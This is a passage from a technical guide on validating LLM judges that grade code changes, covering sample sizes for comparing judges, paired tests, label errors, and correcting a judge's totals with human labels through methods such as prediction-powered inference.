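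Some of those steps may have been improvements too small to show up in the datasets, the smallest of which has only 419 pairs. None of the datasets is about code review, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that other model families behave the same way. But no judge was best on every dataset, so a higher general ranking is a poor reason to skip validation.

A new prompt can change a judge as much as a new model can. When Li told Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade more strictly, it gave exactly the same score on only 26% to 78% of items, depending on the criterion. A prompt that works with one model may also fail with its successor, as Target's team found when it moved a prompt from o3 to GPT-5.

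The team can score the new judge on the labels it already has if nobody tuned the new prompt on them and they still represent current inputs. Each label must keep its original weight, because the old judge's verdicts determined how likely each change was to enter the sample. Suppose the new judge rejects 53 of the 59 bad changes that the old one caught, and 3 of the 5 that it missed. The new judge's detection rate is 88% without weights, against 92% for the old one, but 83% against 79% with weights. The unweighted comparison favours the old judge because the sample contains an unusually large share of the bad changes that it caught. The new judge's weighted lead still depends on the three changes that only it caught, which are far too few to justify a switch.

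## How many labelled examples a comparison of judges needs

Three extra catches are too few to justify replacing a judge. The number needed depends mostly on how often the two judges disagree and on the smallest improvement the team wants to detect.

### The interval around one judge's detection rate

If a judge catches 16 of 20 bad changes, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 58% to 92%. If it catches 160 of 200, the interval runs from 74% to 85%. Both intervals come from Wilson's method, which for a measured share $\hat p$ of $n$ items gives

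$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

Here $n$ is the number of bad changes, because the detection rate is measured only on them. A balanced set of 40 changes and a random sample of 400 real changes, 5% of them bad, both contain 20 bad changes, so they measure the detection rate equally precisely. The random sample measures the false rejection rate much more precisely because it contains more good changes. If the judge rejects 10% of the good changes in each, the interval is 7% to 13% for the random sample (38 of 380) and 3% to 30% for the balanced set (2 of 20).

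The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable in small samples. For a judge that catches 20 of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the observed results, gives the same interval because every new sample is also perfect. Wilson's interval is 84% to 100%. In simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo found that Wilson's method was the best choice for a single pass rate and that bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

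### Counting the items on which two judges differ

Suppose two judges grade the same 100 bad changes, and judge A catches 80 while judge B catches 90. Their separate intervals, 71% to 87% and 83% to 94%, don't account for the fact that both judges graded the same changes. People often overlook this and conclude from the overlap that the judges may be equally good.

Changes that both judges catch, or both miss, don't help to decide which is better. Only the *discordant* items do, where one judge is right and the other wrong. Let $b$ be the number that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right. If the judges are equally good, each discordant item is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test asks how often $b+c$ fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as they did:

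$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

(or 1, if the formula gives more). The same ten-point lead can then be strong evidence or weak evidence.

| Only A right | Only B right | Both right | Both wrong | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 5 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 20 | 70 | 0 | 0.099 |

The test can reach the 5% level only with at least six discordant items. With five, the p-value is $2/2^5 \approx 0.06$ even if all five favour the same judge.

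The exact test is slightly too conservative, because item counts are whole numbers and rarely give a p-value of exactly 5%. A variant called mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the middle row's $p$ from 0.041 to 0.027. Arawjo recommends it for small sets. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated comparisons on 500 items that should have detected a real difference 80% of the time. The exact test typically detected it 76% of the time and mid-p 79%, and both had false-alarm rates close to 5%.

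A team also needs to know how large the difference might be. Arawjo recommends an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one to each count of discordant items before applying the usual formula. In the middle row, the interval runs from 1 to 19 points, so B is probably better, but perhaps by very little.

### The sample-size formula

Score each item +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is B's lead. If the true lead is $\delta$ and a share $s$ of items is discordant, a single score has variance $s-\delta^2$, or $s$ if there is no true lead. A 5% two-sided test needs the observed lead to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. Solving for the number of items gives

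$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{s}+0.84\sqrt{s-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,s}{\delta^2}.$$

With 20% of items discordant, detecting a 10-point lead takes about 155 items, a 5-point lead 626, and a 2-point lead about 3,900. The 100 bad changes in the example were too few, so a team using them would miss a true 10-point lead about four times in ten.

| Discordant share | 10-point lead | 5-point lead | 2-point lead |
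|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | impossible | 155 | 980 |
| 10% | 77 | 312 | 1,960 |
| 20% | 155 | 626 | 3,920 |
| 30% | 234 | 940 | 5,880 |
| 40% | 312 | 1,254 | 7,850 |

The number of labelled examples needed is almost proportional to the discordant share, so a small pilot to estimate that share is well worth running. The share may be small for two versions of one prompt and large for judges built on unrelated models. The formula also works for judges that give scores if the variance of the per-item difference in error replaces $s-\delta^2$. It assumes that every item has the same weight, so a sample that over-represents rejected changes needs more items.

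If the comparison is about detection, all of these items have to be bad changes. When 5% of inputs are bad, finding 155 bad changes takes about 3,100 random draws. The team can run both judges on all 3,100 changes and label only those on which the verdicts differ, because the test uses only those. If the judges disagree on 20% of the bad changes and 10% of the good ones, the team needs about 330 labels. Like labelling only rejected changes, this shows which judge catches more bad changes but not either judge's detection rate.

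### How much pairing saves

Kotawala measured the benefit of pairing in 40 comparisons between two models, using the answers of five small open models to four sets of questions on a public leaderboard. In every comparison, the paired formula required fewer questions than the usual unpaired one, by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39, with a median of 2.15. The saving is roughly $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' right and wrong answers. The same arithmetic applies to judges grading code, and their correlation is probably positive too, because LLM judges tend to overlook the same bugs. The saving in labels is twice as large, because two judges tested on separate sets need two sets of labels, while paired judges share one.

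To check the formula, Kotawala picked three of the 40 comparisons and repeatedly drew samples of the recommended size from the real results. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

It is easy to be off by a factor of two when adapting a sample-size formula meant for separate groups. If two models have accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, testing them on separate questions would require about 1,470 questions each. Reducing this by 30% to allow for the correlation gives about 1,030, close to the paired formula's 1,028. Kotawala warns against starting from 736, which counts the variation of only one model. The same reduction would then give 515, half the number needed.

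### A comparison of prompts on 400 items

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether better prompts improve LLM judges. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, compared 400 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. Each model used a plain prompt and several alternatives, such as one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Another, position swapping, asks for a verdict twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and declares a tie if the verdicts conflict. A combined version uses both methods and a scoring rubric.

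Soumik estimates that 400 items are enough to detect an improvement of 4 to 5 points if 40 to 50 of them are discordant. According to the published counts, many of the comparisons had more discordant items than that. The last column gives the result of the sample-size formula for each count.

| Model and new prompt | Only plain prompt right | Only new prompt right | Detectable improvement, in points |
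|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, combined | 23 | 69 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined | 17 | 47 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 33 | 62 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, position swap | 16 | 19 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o, position swap | 30 | 39 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o, combined | 39 | 42 | 6.3 |

The study was large enough to establish Claude's 11.5-point gain from the combined prompt, but not to show whether position swapping helps GPT-4o, where the interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6. Detecting a true gain of 2 points with that much discordance would take about 3,400 comparisons, slightly more than the 3,355 in all of MT-Bench. Soumik rightly warns against reading the non-significant results as evidence of no effect.

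It is much harder to separate the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues ranked on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, because judges next to each other in the ranking differ by an average of only 0.6 points of kappa. The formula is for accuracy, and with 20% of items discordant, detecting a lead of 0.6 points of accuracy would take about 44,000 comparisons. If chance agreement is one third, however, 0.6 points of kappa correspond to only 0.4 points of accuracy, which would take about 98,000 comparisons to detect.

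### Several changes from one repository

The formula treats items as independent. If a team picks ten repositories and draws 20 changes from each, a judge that copes badly with one project's style may get most of that project's changes wrong, so the 200 changes contain less information than 200 from separate projects. The usual correction multiplies the requirement by the *design effect*,

$$1+(m-1)\,r,$$

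where $m$ is the average number of items per repository and $r$ is the correlation between items from the same one. For a comparison, the relevant correlation is in the *difference* between the judges. If both find the same repository hard, the difficulty largely cancels out.

With five changes per repository and a within-repository correlation of 0.1, the number of bad changes needed rises by a factor of 1.4, from 155 to 217. With 20 changes per repository, the factor is 2.9 and the number needed is 450. Sampling a few changes from many repositories is therefore better than sampling many from a few.

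Even a tiny correlation between examples in the same group greatly increases the number needed when the groups are large. Kotawala compared the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But the lead varied heavily by subject, giving a correlation of 0.036 between questions in the same subject. With about 859 questions per subject, that raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the whole test contains. After this correction, the test could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models, compared with four before.

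The team doesn't need the correction if it draws its changes at random from everything the judge grades and wants a conclusion about that same stream of changes. It does need the correction if it has sampled only some repositories and wants to know which judge would do better on others. MT-Bench has a similar problem, since Soumik's 400 comparisons come from only 80 questions.

### Comparing many judges

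Comparing five judges in pairs takes ten tests. If the judges are all equally good and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will show a significant difference at the 5% threshold. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides that threshold by the number of comparisons. This raises the number of items needed from 155 to 264 for ten comparisons, and to slightly more than twice 155 for the 45 pairs among ten judges.

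A team that only wants to know whether any of four new judges beats its current one has to correct for four comparisons instead of the ten possible among all five judges. It needs about 1.4 times as many items as for a single comparison, and it should choose the four comparisons before seeing the results. Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni's. It tests the smallest of $m$ $p$-values against $0.05/m$, the next smallest against $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

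Soumik applied Holm's method to 20 comparisons but reports in some places that three results remained significant and in others that only two did. The difference is Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning. This gain has the third-smallest $p$-value, so it is significant only if $p$ is below 0.05/18, or 0.0028. It meets that threshold in a regression ($p$ = 0.0009) but not in McNemar's test ($p$ = 0.004), so it is less certain than the other two results.

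Repeatedly testing a comparison as labels come in produces extra false alarms, as do repeated checks for a changed judge. Kotawala found that accounting for continuous checking roughly doubled the number of items needed on MMLU-Pro.

### Picking the winner on the set that scored it

Correcting the threshold doesn't correct the winner's score. The judge with the highest score is usually good, but it is also likely to have been lucky on those particular items. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the luck. If the candidates' measured scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $h^2$ of their variance reflects real differences, then the best of $K$ candidates overstates its true quality on average by

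$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average of the highest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, 1.16 for five draws and 1.87 for 20.

Suppose the true detection rates of five judges have a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement adds random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the winner, meaning the judge with the highest measured rate, will appear 4.2 points better than a typical candidate, but only 1.3 of those points will be real. With 20 candidates, the winner will appear 6.7 points better, and 2.1 of those points will be real. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the random errors, so the winner among five candidates will appear 2.9 points better, and 1.9 of those points will be real. More labels therefore make the winner's score more accurate and make the team more likely to pick a good judge.

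The same thing happens when a team tries one new prompt at a time and keeps it if it scores higher. If the standard error of the difference is 3 points, a prompt that is really 3 points worse than the current one will still score higher 16% of the time. When it does, the measured difference is on average 4.6 points too favourable to the new prompt. A series of such decisions can make the judge worse while its recorded score keeps rising.

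The team should choose the judge on one part of its labelled sample and score it on the other, just as it should when adjusting a prompt. The second part has to be large enough by itself to confirm that the chosen judge beats the current one. If that takes 155 bad changes, the team needs them in addition to the ones it used to choose the judge.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose splitting the items many times and averaging the results, so the outcome depends less on any one split. They tested this on prompts tuned for MMLU-Pro questions with 11 open models, and found that scoring the winning prompt on the data used to select it could reverse the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. However, their method gives every shortlisted prompt some weight instead of picking one. With the setting in their main experiments, a prompt that scores 10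 percentage points higher gets only about 11% more weight. The result is close to the average of the shortlist, so the plain split is better for a team that will deploy a single judge.

### Wrong labels

If a share $e$ of labels is wrong at random, each wrong label turns a win for one judge into a win for the other. The number of discordant items stays the same, but a true lead of $\delta$ shrinks to $(1-2e)\,\delta$, so the requirement grows by a factor of about

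$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}.$$

With 5% of labels wrong, that is 1.23. With 10% it is 1.56, which raises 155 items to about 243.

Label errors distort comparisons of detection rates more when bad changes are rare. With 5% of changes bad and 2% of labels wrong, as in the earlier example, 28% of the changes labelled bad are really good. If the judges differ only in how many truly bad changes they catch, the better judge's measured lead falls by the same 28%, and the test needs nearly twice as many changes labelled bad. Rechecking every "bad" label usually takes less work than finding that many more. Extra labels also can't fix errors that favour one judge, such as those in labels written by a model related to it.

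### Running a judge again is not a new item

Suppose a team has only 20 labelled bad changes and runs its judge ten times on each. This gives 200 verdicts, of which perhaps 160 are right. Treating them as 200 separate items would give a confidence interval of 74% to 85%, but the team has still tested the judge on only 20 changes.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. *Data noise* comes from which items happened to be in the set, and *prediction noise* from a model answering the same item differently each time. With $n$ items and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

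$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{data}}+\frac{V_{\text{prediction}}}{K}\right).$$

More runs reduce only the second term, prediction noise. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time overall, but its verdict varies between runs on a quarter of the changes, where it gives its usual verdict 80% of the time. The total variance for one run is then 0.16, of which 0.04 is prediction noise. With 20 changes and one run, the standard error is 8.9 points. Ten runs reduce it to 7.9 and unlimited runs to 7.7, but 40 changes with one run each reduce it to 6.3. Doubling the number of changes reduces the standard error more than any number of reruns, unless prediction noise is more than half of the total variance.

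When Wang compared pairs of models answering questions, prediction noise was often the larger part of the total noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that answer each problem once must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. But a model's programs can vary far more than a judge's choice between accept and reject. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews with Opus at high effort, its verdicts didn't change, so rerunning a judge like that would improve a comparison very little, if at all.

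Repeated runs are useful for measuring how much a judge's verdicts vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan used the 50 runs on each pair of answers to calculate how many runs a majority vote needs to match the verdict of all 50. On average, a majority vote of three runs matched it 90% of the time, and a vote of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. Three runs were enough to reach 95% on the 14 pairs with the steadiest verdicts, but the other 15 pairs needed 15 runs to reach even 90%.

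Those 11 runs recover the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. GPT-4o-mini's majority favoured the first answer in 21 of the 29 pairs, and more votes won't remove such a preference. Yagubyan calls minority verdicts "incorrect outcomes", although the study had no human labels to show which verdicts were correct. The 50 runs also don't make up for having only 29 pairs. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of them, or 76%, but with so few pairs the interval runs from 58% to 88%.

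Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, is often cheaper than taking a majority vote over several runs. Setting it to zero cut the average share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A team that does use a majority vote should test it as a separate judge.

### Showing that a cheaper judge is good enough

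Teams often want to show that a cheaper judge is about as good as an expensive one. A non-significant difference doesn't show this, because a small enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two judges. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared a Gemini model with human raters at noticing faults deliberately added to recorded calls. They tested 48 combinations of a fault and a quality rating, with at most eight clips each, and 41 showed no significant difference. They attribute this to a lack of statistical power and say it doesn't demonstrate equivalence. With eight clips, a paired test can find a significant difference only if, on at least six of them, one judge notices the fault and the other doesn't. When they applied a paired test, only two of the 48 differences remained significant.

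To show that the cheaper judge is good enough, the team first sets a *margin*, the largest drop in detection rate it would accept. It then calculates a confidence interval for the cheaper judge's detection rate minus the expensive one's. With a 5-point margin, the cheaper judge is *non-inferior* if the whole interval lies above −5. An interval from −4 to +3 meets that condition and one from −9 to +8 doesn't, though neither shows a significant difference.

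The team should set the margin by weighing the additional errors it allows against the money saved. If 500 of 10,000 changes are bad, a 5-point drop in the detection rate lets through 25 more bad changes. The team has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it could choose one that the cheaper judge meets. The false rejection rate needs a margin too, or a cheap judge could pass by rejecting nearly everything.

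If the judges are truly equal, an 80% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority at the one-sided 5% level takes about

$$n=\frac{(1.64+0.84)^2\,s}{M^2}\approx\frac{6.18\,s}{M^2}$$

items for a margin $M$. With 20% of items discordant and a 5-point margin, that is 495. If the cheaper judge is really 2 points worse, only 3 points remain before the margin, and the requirement rises to about 1,370. At that discordant share, the 55 wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' study could reliably support only a margin of about 15 points.

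Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) applied this kind of reasoning in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, with three LLM judges on nine sets of human-labelled items. The LLM judges cost between 29 and 325 times as much as Jev for the same work. Rao and Callison-Burch declared *parity* if the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Of the 27 comparisons, 8 showed parity and 8 showed a significant difference, 4 of them in Jev's favour. The other 11 were inconclusive, and a simple significance test would not have distinguished them from the 8 at parity.

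They disclose that they chose the 5-point margin after the fact, and they give the smallest margin that each comparison would support so that readers can apply a margin of their own. In one comparison, a second model of the same kind was both significantly different from an LLM judge and at parity with it, which is possible because a difference can be real and still too small to matter.

Wrong labels are more dangerous here than in a test for a difference, because they make the judges look closer in accuracy than they are. That makes it harder to show that one judge is better, but easier to accept a worse one as good enough. With 10% of labels wrong, a cheaper judge that is 6 points worse appears only 4.8 points worse, and with enough items it would pass a 5-point margin.

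### A planning table

The table assumes that 5% of real changes are bad and that 20% of the relevant items are discordant. Comparisons use a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, and the non-inferiority rows use a one-sided 5% test. The third column applies to detection rates and the fourth to false rejection rates. Both columns give the number of changes to draw, but for comparisons the team can save labels by checking only the changes on which the judges differ. If a team has both clustering and multiple comparisons, the two factors multiply. Kim separately calculates how many human ratings are needed when a judge compares two systems.

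| Aim | Bad or good changes needed | Random draws, if they must be bad | Random draws, if they must be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a detection rate near 80% to within 10 points | 62 | 1,240 | – |
| Measure it to within 5 points | 246 | 4,920 | – |
| Detect a 10-point lead | 155 | 3,100 | 163 |
| Detect a 5-point lead | 626 | 12,500 | 660 |
| Detect a 2-point lead | 3,900 | 78,000 | 4,100 |
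| Detect a 10-point lead with five changes per repository, correlated at 0.1 | 217 | 4,340 | 228 |
| Detect a 10-point lead between any two of five judges | 264 | 5,280 | 278 |
| Show that an equally good judge is at most 10 points worse | 124 | 2,480 | 131 |
| Show that an equally good judge is at most 5 points worse | 495 | 9,900 | 521 |
| Show that a judge 2 points worse is at most 5 points worse | 1,370 | 27,400 | 1,440 |

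## Correcting a judge's totals with human labels

A team that has labelled real changes to validate a judge can use the same labels to correct the judge's totals, such as the share of an agent's changes that are bad. The correction doesn't change individual verdicts, so it doesn't help a gate, but it can make an overall figure or a comparison between systems much more trustworthy.

### From the share rejected to the share that is bad

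The code judge in the running example rejects 13.5% of real changes, although only 5% are bad. With a detection rate of $d$, a false rejection rate of $f$ and a base rate of $b$, a judge rejects a share

$$y = d\,b + f\,(1-b)$$

of everything. Solving for $b$ gives the correction:

$$b=\frac{y-f}{d-f}.$$

With the judge's rates, that is (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 5%.

False rejections raise the raw figure, and missed bad changes lower it. For this judge, these errors cancel out when a third of the changes are bad. The raw figure is too high when fewer are bad and too low when more are. For example, if 60% of an agent's changes were bad, the judge would reject only 52%.

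Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add a confidence interval. The interval allows for two kinds of uncertainty, because the judge has graded a limited number of items and people have labelled far fewer. In large samples, the variance of the corrected figure is

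$$\frac{1}{(d-f)^2}\left[\frac{y(1-y)}{n}+\frac{b^2\,d(1-d)}{m_{\text{bad}}}+\frac{(1-b)^2 f(1-f)}{m_{\text{good}}}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of items judged, and $m_{\text{bad}}$ and $m_{\text{good}}$ are the numbers of labelled bad and good items. More verdicts shrink only the first term.

The interval can be very wide. If the team estimates $d$ and $f$ from 50 bad and 50 good curated changes and has 10,000 verdicts on real ones, Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval of 0% to 14% for the bad share. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false rejection rate, because 95% of real changes are good and five false rejections in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 21%. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would assign about 82 of the 100 to good changes and cut the standard error from 5.8 percentage points to 4.6.

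In simulations with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, the interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every base rate tested, while an ordinary interval around the raw figure almost never did.

With few labels, the estimated error rates can be far off, and dividing by $d-f$ magnifies the mistake. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bad share and both error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that the labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. When items were also grouped by the judge's confidence, it lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

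### When the curated set differs from real inputs

Lee and colleagues prove that, given the judge's true error rates, the correction stays unbiased when the base rate differs between the labelled set and the items being graded. A balanced set can therefore correct totals for a stream in which 5% of changes are bad. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) checked this on real human preferences by varying the mix of labels in the calibration set from 30:70 to 70:30. The formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points. Their own method, which learns from the judge's numerical scores, was off by 14 points at the extremes.

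The proof requires the judge to have the same detection and false rejection rates on both sets. Landesberg and Narayan changed how many items of each label went into the set, which leaves those rates roughly unchanged. A curated set usually has a different case mix as well, and then the requirement is not met.

Suppose the judge detects 80% of bad changes on the curated set but only 50% of real ones. It rejects 0.5 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 12% of real changes. The team, still using 80%, estimates that (0.12 − 0.10)/0.70 = 2.9% of changes are bad, although the true rate is still 5%. The team can't tell from the calculation that its estimate is wrong.

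An error in the false rejection rate distorts the corrected share more when bad changes are rare. If the real rate is 12% instead of 10%, the corrected share comes out at 7.7%. If the real rate is 5%, the corrected share is −1.8%, which is impossible, so the team at least knows something is wrong. At this base rate, each point of error in $f$ shifts the answer by about 1.4 points, and each point of error in $d$ shifts it by only 0.07 points. A team short of time should therefore check $f$ on real changes first, especially since $f$ is easier to measure than $d$.

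Lee and colleagues suggest calculating separate error rates for groups of items, such as short and long responses, then correcting each group and averaging the results. This works for differences visible without a label, such as the size of a change, but not for differences in the share of subtle bugs.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* in 2023. It needs no error rates from a curated set, but it does need labels on a random sample of the same items that the judge grades. For the 10,000 real changes it works like this:

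1. Run the judge on all 10,000 changes and average its verdicts, counting a rejection as 1 and an acceptance as 0. The average is 13.5%.
2. Draw 400 of those changes at random and have people label them. Say they find 22 bad changes (5.5%), and the judge rejected 58 of the 400 (14.5%).
3. Subtract the judge's average on the sample from the human average. The difference is −9 points.
4. Add that difference to the judge's average over all the changes: 13.5% − 9 = 4.5%.

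The random sample measures the judge's error on the real inputs themselves, so it doesn't matter if their case mix differs from the curated set's. If the team sampled rejected and accepted changes at different rates, it has to weight each difference between the human and judge labels to account for those rates. The table shows each method's average estimate when the true share is 5%.

| Method | Real detection rate 80%, as on the curated set | Real detection rate 50% |
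|---|---|---|
| Raw share rejected | 13.5% | 12.0% |
| Error-rate formula, curated labels | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Prediction-powered, curated labels | 18.5% | 17.0% |
| Prediction-powered, random real labels | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The third row shows why the method must not use labels from a balanced set. In that set, half the changes are bad and the judge rejects 45%, so the correction adds 5 points to the judge's figure for real inputs, which was already too high.

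This simple version can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge is poor. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat b=\bar h+\lambda\,(\bar y_{\text{all}}-\bar y_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\bar h$ is the human average on the sample and the two $\bar y$ are the judge's averages. With $\lambda=1$ this is the calculation above, and with $\lambda=0$ it ignores the judge. The best weight for the code judge is about 0.28. The judge rejected slightly more of the sample than of the whole, a hint that the sample happened to contain too many bad changes, so the estimate moves from 5.5% to 5.2%.

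### What the judge's verdicts are worth in labels

The benefit depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. If people label $N_{\text{lab}}$ of $N$ judged items, the result is about as precise as one from

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\dfrac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

human labels with no judge. With 100 labels, 2,000 judged items and a squared correlation of 0.4, this *effective sample size* is about 161. Judging a million items instead of 2,000 would raise it only to 167.

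With the code judge's 0.20 on real changes, combining 400 human labels with 10,000 judge verdicts gives an estimate about as precise as 495 human labels would give alone. The judge's 0.49 on its balanced set would suggest 755.

The next table gives the standard error of the estimated bad share, in percentage points, for the code judge with 100 random labels and 10,000 verdicts.

| Method | 5% of changes bad | 50% of changes bad |
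|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Error-rate formula | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda=1$ | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Prediction-powered, best $\lambda$ | 2.0 | 3.6 |

When bad changes are rare, two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than the human labels alone. Most of the judge's rejections are false alarms in that case, and correcting for them adds more noise than the judge's verdicts remove.

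### Differences that only the judge sees

A judge whose error rates differ between two systems can rank them wrongly or find a difference where none exists. Suppose half the changes from each of two coding agents are bad. The judge detects 95% of the first agent's bad changes and wrongly rejects 15% of its good ones, perhaps because it is biased against that agent's style. For the second agent, the rates are 85% and 5%. The judge classifies 90% of each agent's changes correctly, and its kappa across both agents is 0.80. Yet it rejects 55% of the first agent's changes and 45% of the second's.

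An ordinary significance test would find a difference about half the time with 200 changes from each agent, and almost always with 1,000 from each. A single correction for both agents wouldn't help either, because the judge's errors cancel in the pooled sample, so the team needs a labelled sample from each agent.

Arawjo simulated many comparisons of this kind between equally good systems, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference only 5% of the time. On rating scales, tests on uncorrected judge scores gave the most false positives when the judge's agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation, was between 0.80 and 0.90. The rate fell to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. A likely reason is that a less accurate judge makes many random errors that partly hide its favouritism, while a more accurate judge makes fewer. For pass-or-fail scores, higher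 kappa reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce about 37% false positives. Arawjo made some of the simulated biases severe on purpose, so 37% is a possible rate rather than a typical one. After prediction-powered correction, the false positive rate stayed near 5%.

Real judges' scores can also show a difference between groups that human scores don't. Arawjo took 860 essays on four topics that trained raters had scored almost equally. Six LLMs also scored the essays, and their average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores in a labelled sample. A test on the LLM scores found a significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the full set of human scores showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). Arawjo then ran the corrected test 300 times, each time with a different random sample of 30 human-scored essays per topic, and it found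 a difference in 5% of the runs.

A judge's errors can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, a new prompt made an assistant's feedback 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but shorter. The judge scored longer answers higher, so its raw scores showed no difference between the two versions. With 15 human labels for each version, the correction detected the improvement in about 63% of repetitions.

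Arawjo's free Python package, evalstats, makes these corrections automatically. The accompanying advice is to label at least 30 randomly chosen items per system, and to correct the result even if the judge seems to agree well with the human labels. For comparisons on shared tasks, people should label every system's output on the same tasks. Thirty is a minimum, and it is too few for rare failures. If 5% of changes are bad, about one sample of 30 in five will contain no bad changes. Perfect agreement on all 30 labels can also mislead, because the calculated correction is then zero and the method treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per system, one for each kind of error.

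Correction doesn't always improve a ranking. Lee and colleagues used LLM judges to rank six chatbots by how often people preferred their answers, then corrected the scores using a tenth of the human votes. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave the right order in 100 random splits of the data, while the corrected scores did in 37. GPT-4.1's raw scores gave the right order in 86 splits, but correction lowered that to 46 because using so few votes added more noise than the bias it removed. With 40% of the votes, correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the number of splits with the right order from 61 to 75.

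### Asking a second judge instead

Teams without human labels often check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this check in a preregistered study. Five LLM judges compared the pairs of answers from 4,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The votes covered nine chatbots, and in 23 pairs of chatbots people clearly preferred one.

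Han and Kim then asked how many verdicts each judge needed to pick the same winner as the voters in at least 95% of repeated samples. They tried 25 and 50 verdicts, and also 100 where a pair had enough votes.

| Judge | Pairs recovered, of 23 | Not recovered at any size tested | Kappa with single votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 1 | 0.30 |
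| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17 | 6 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 8 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 16 | 0.05 |

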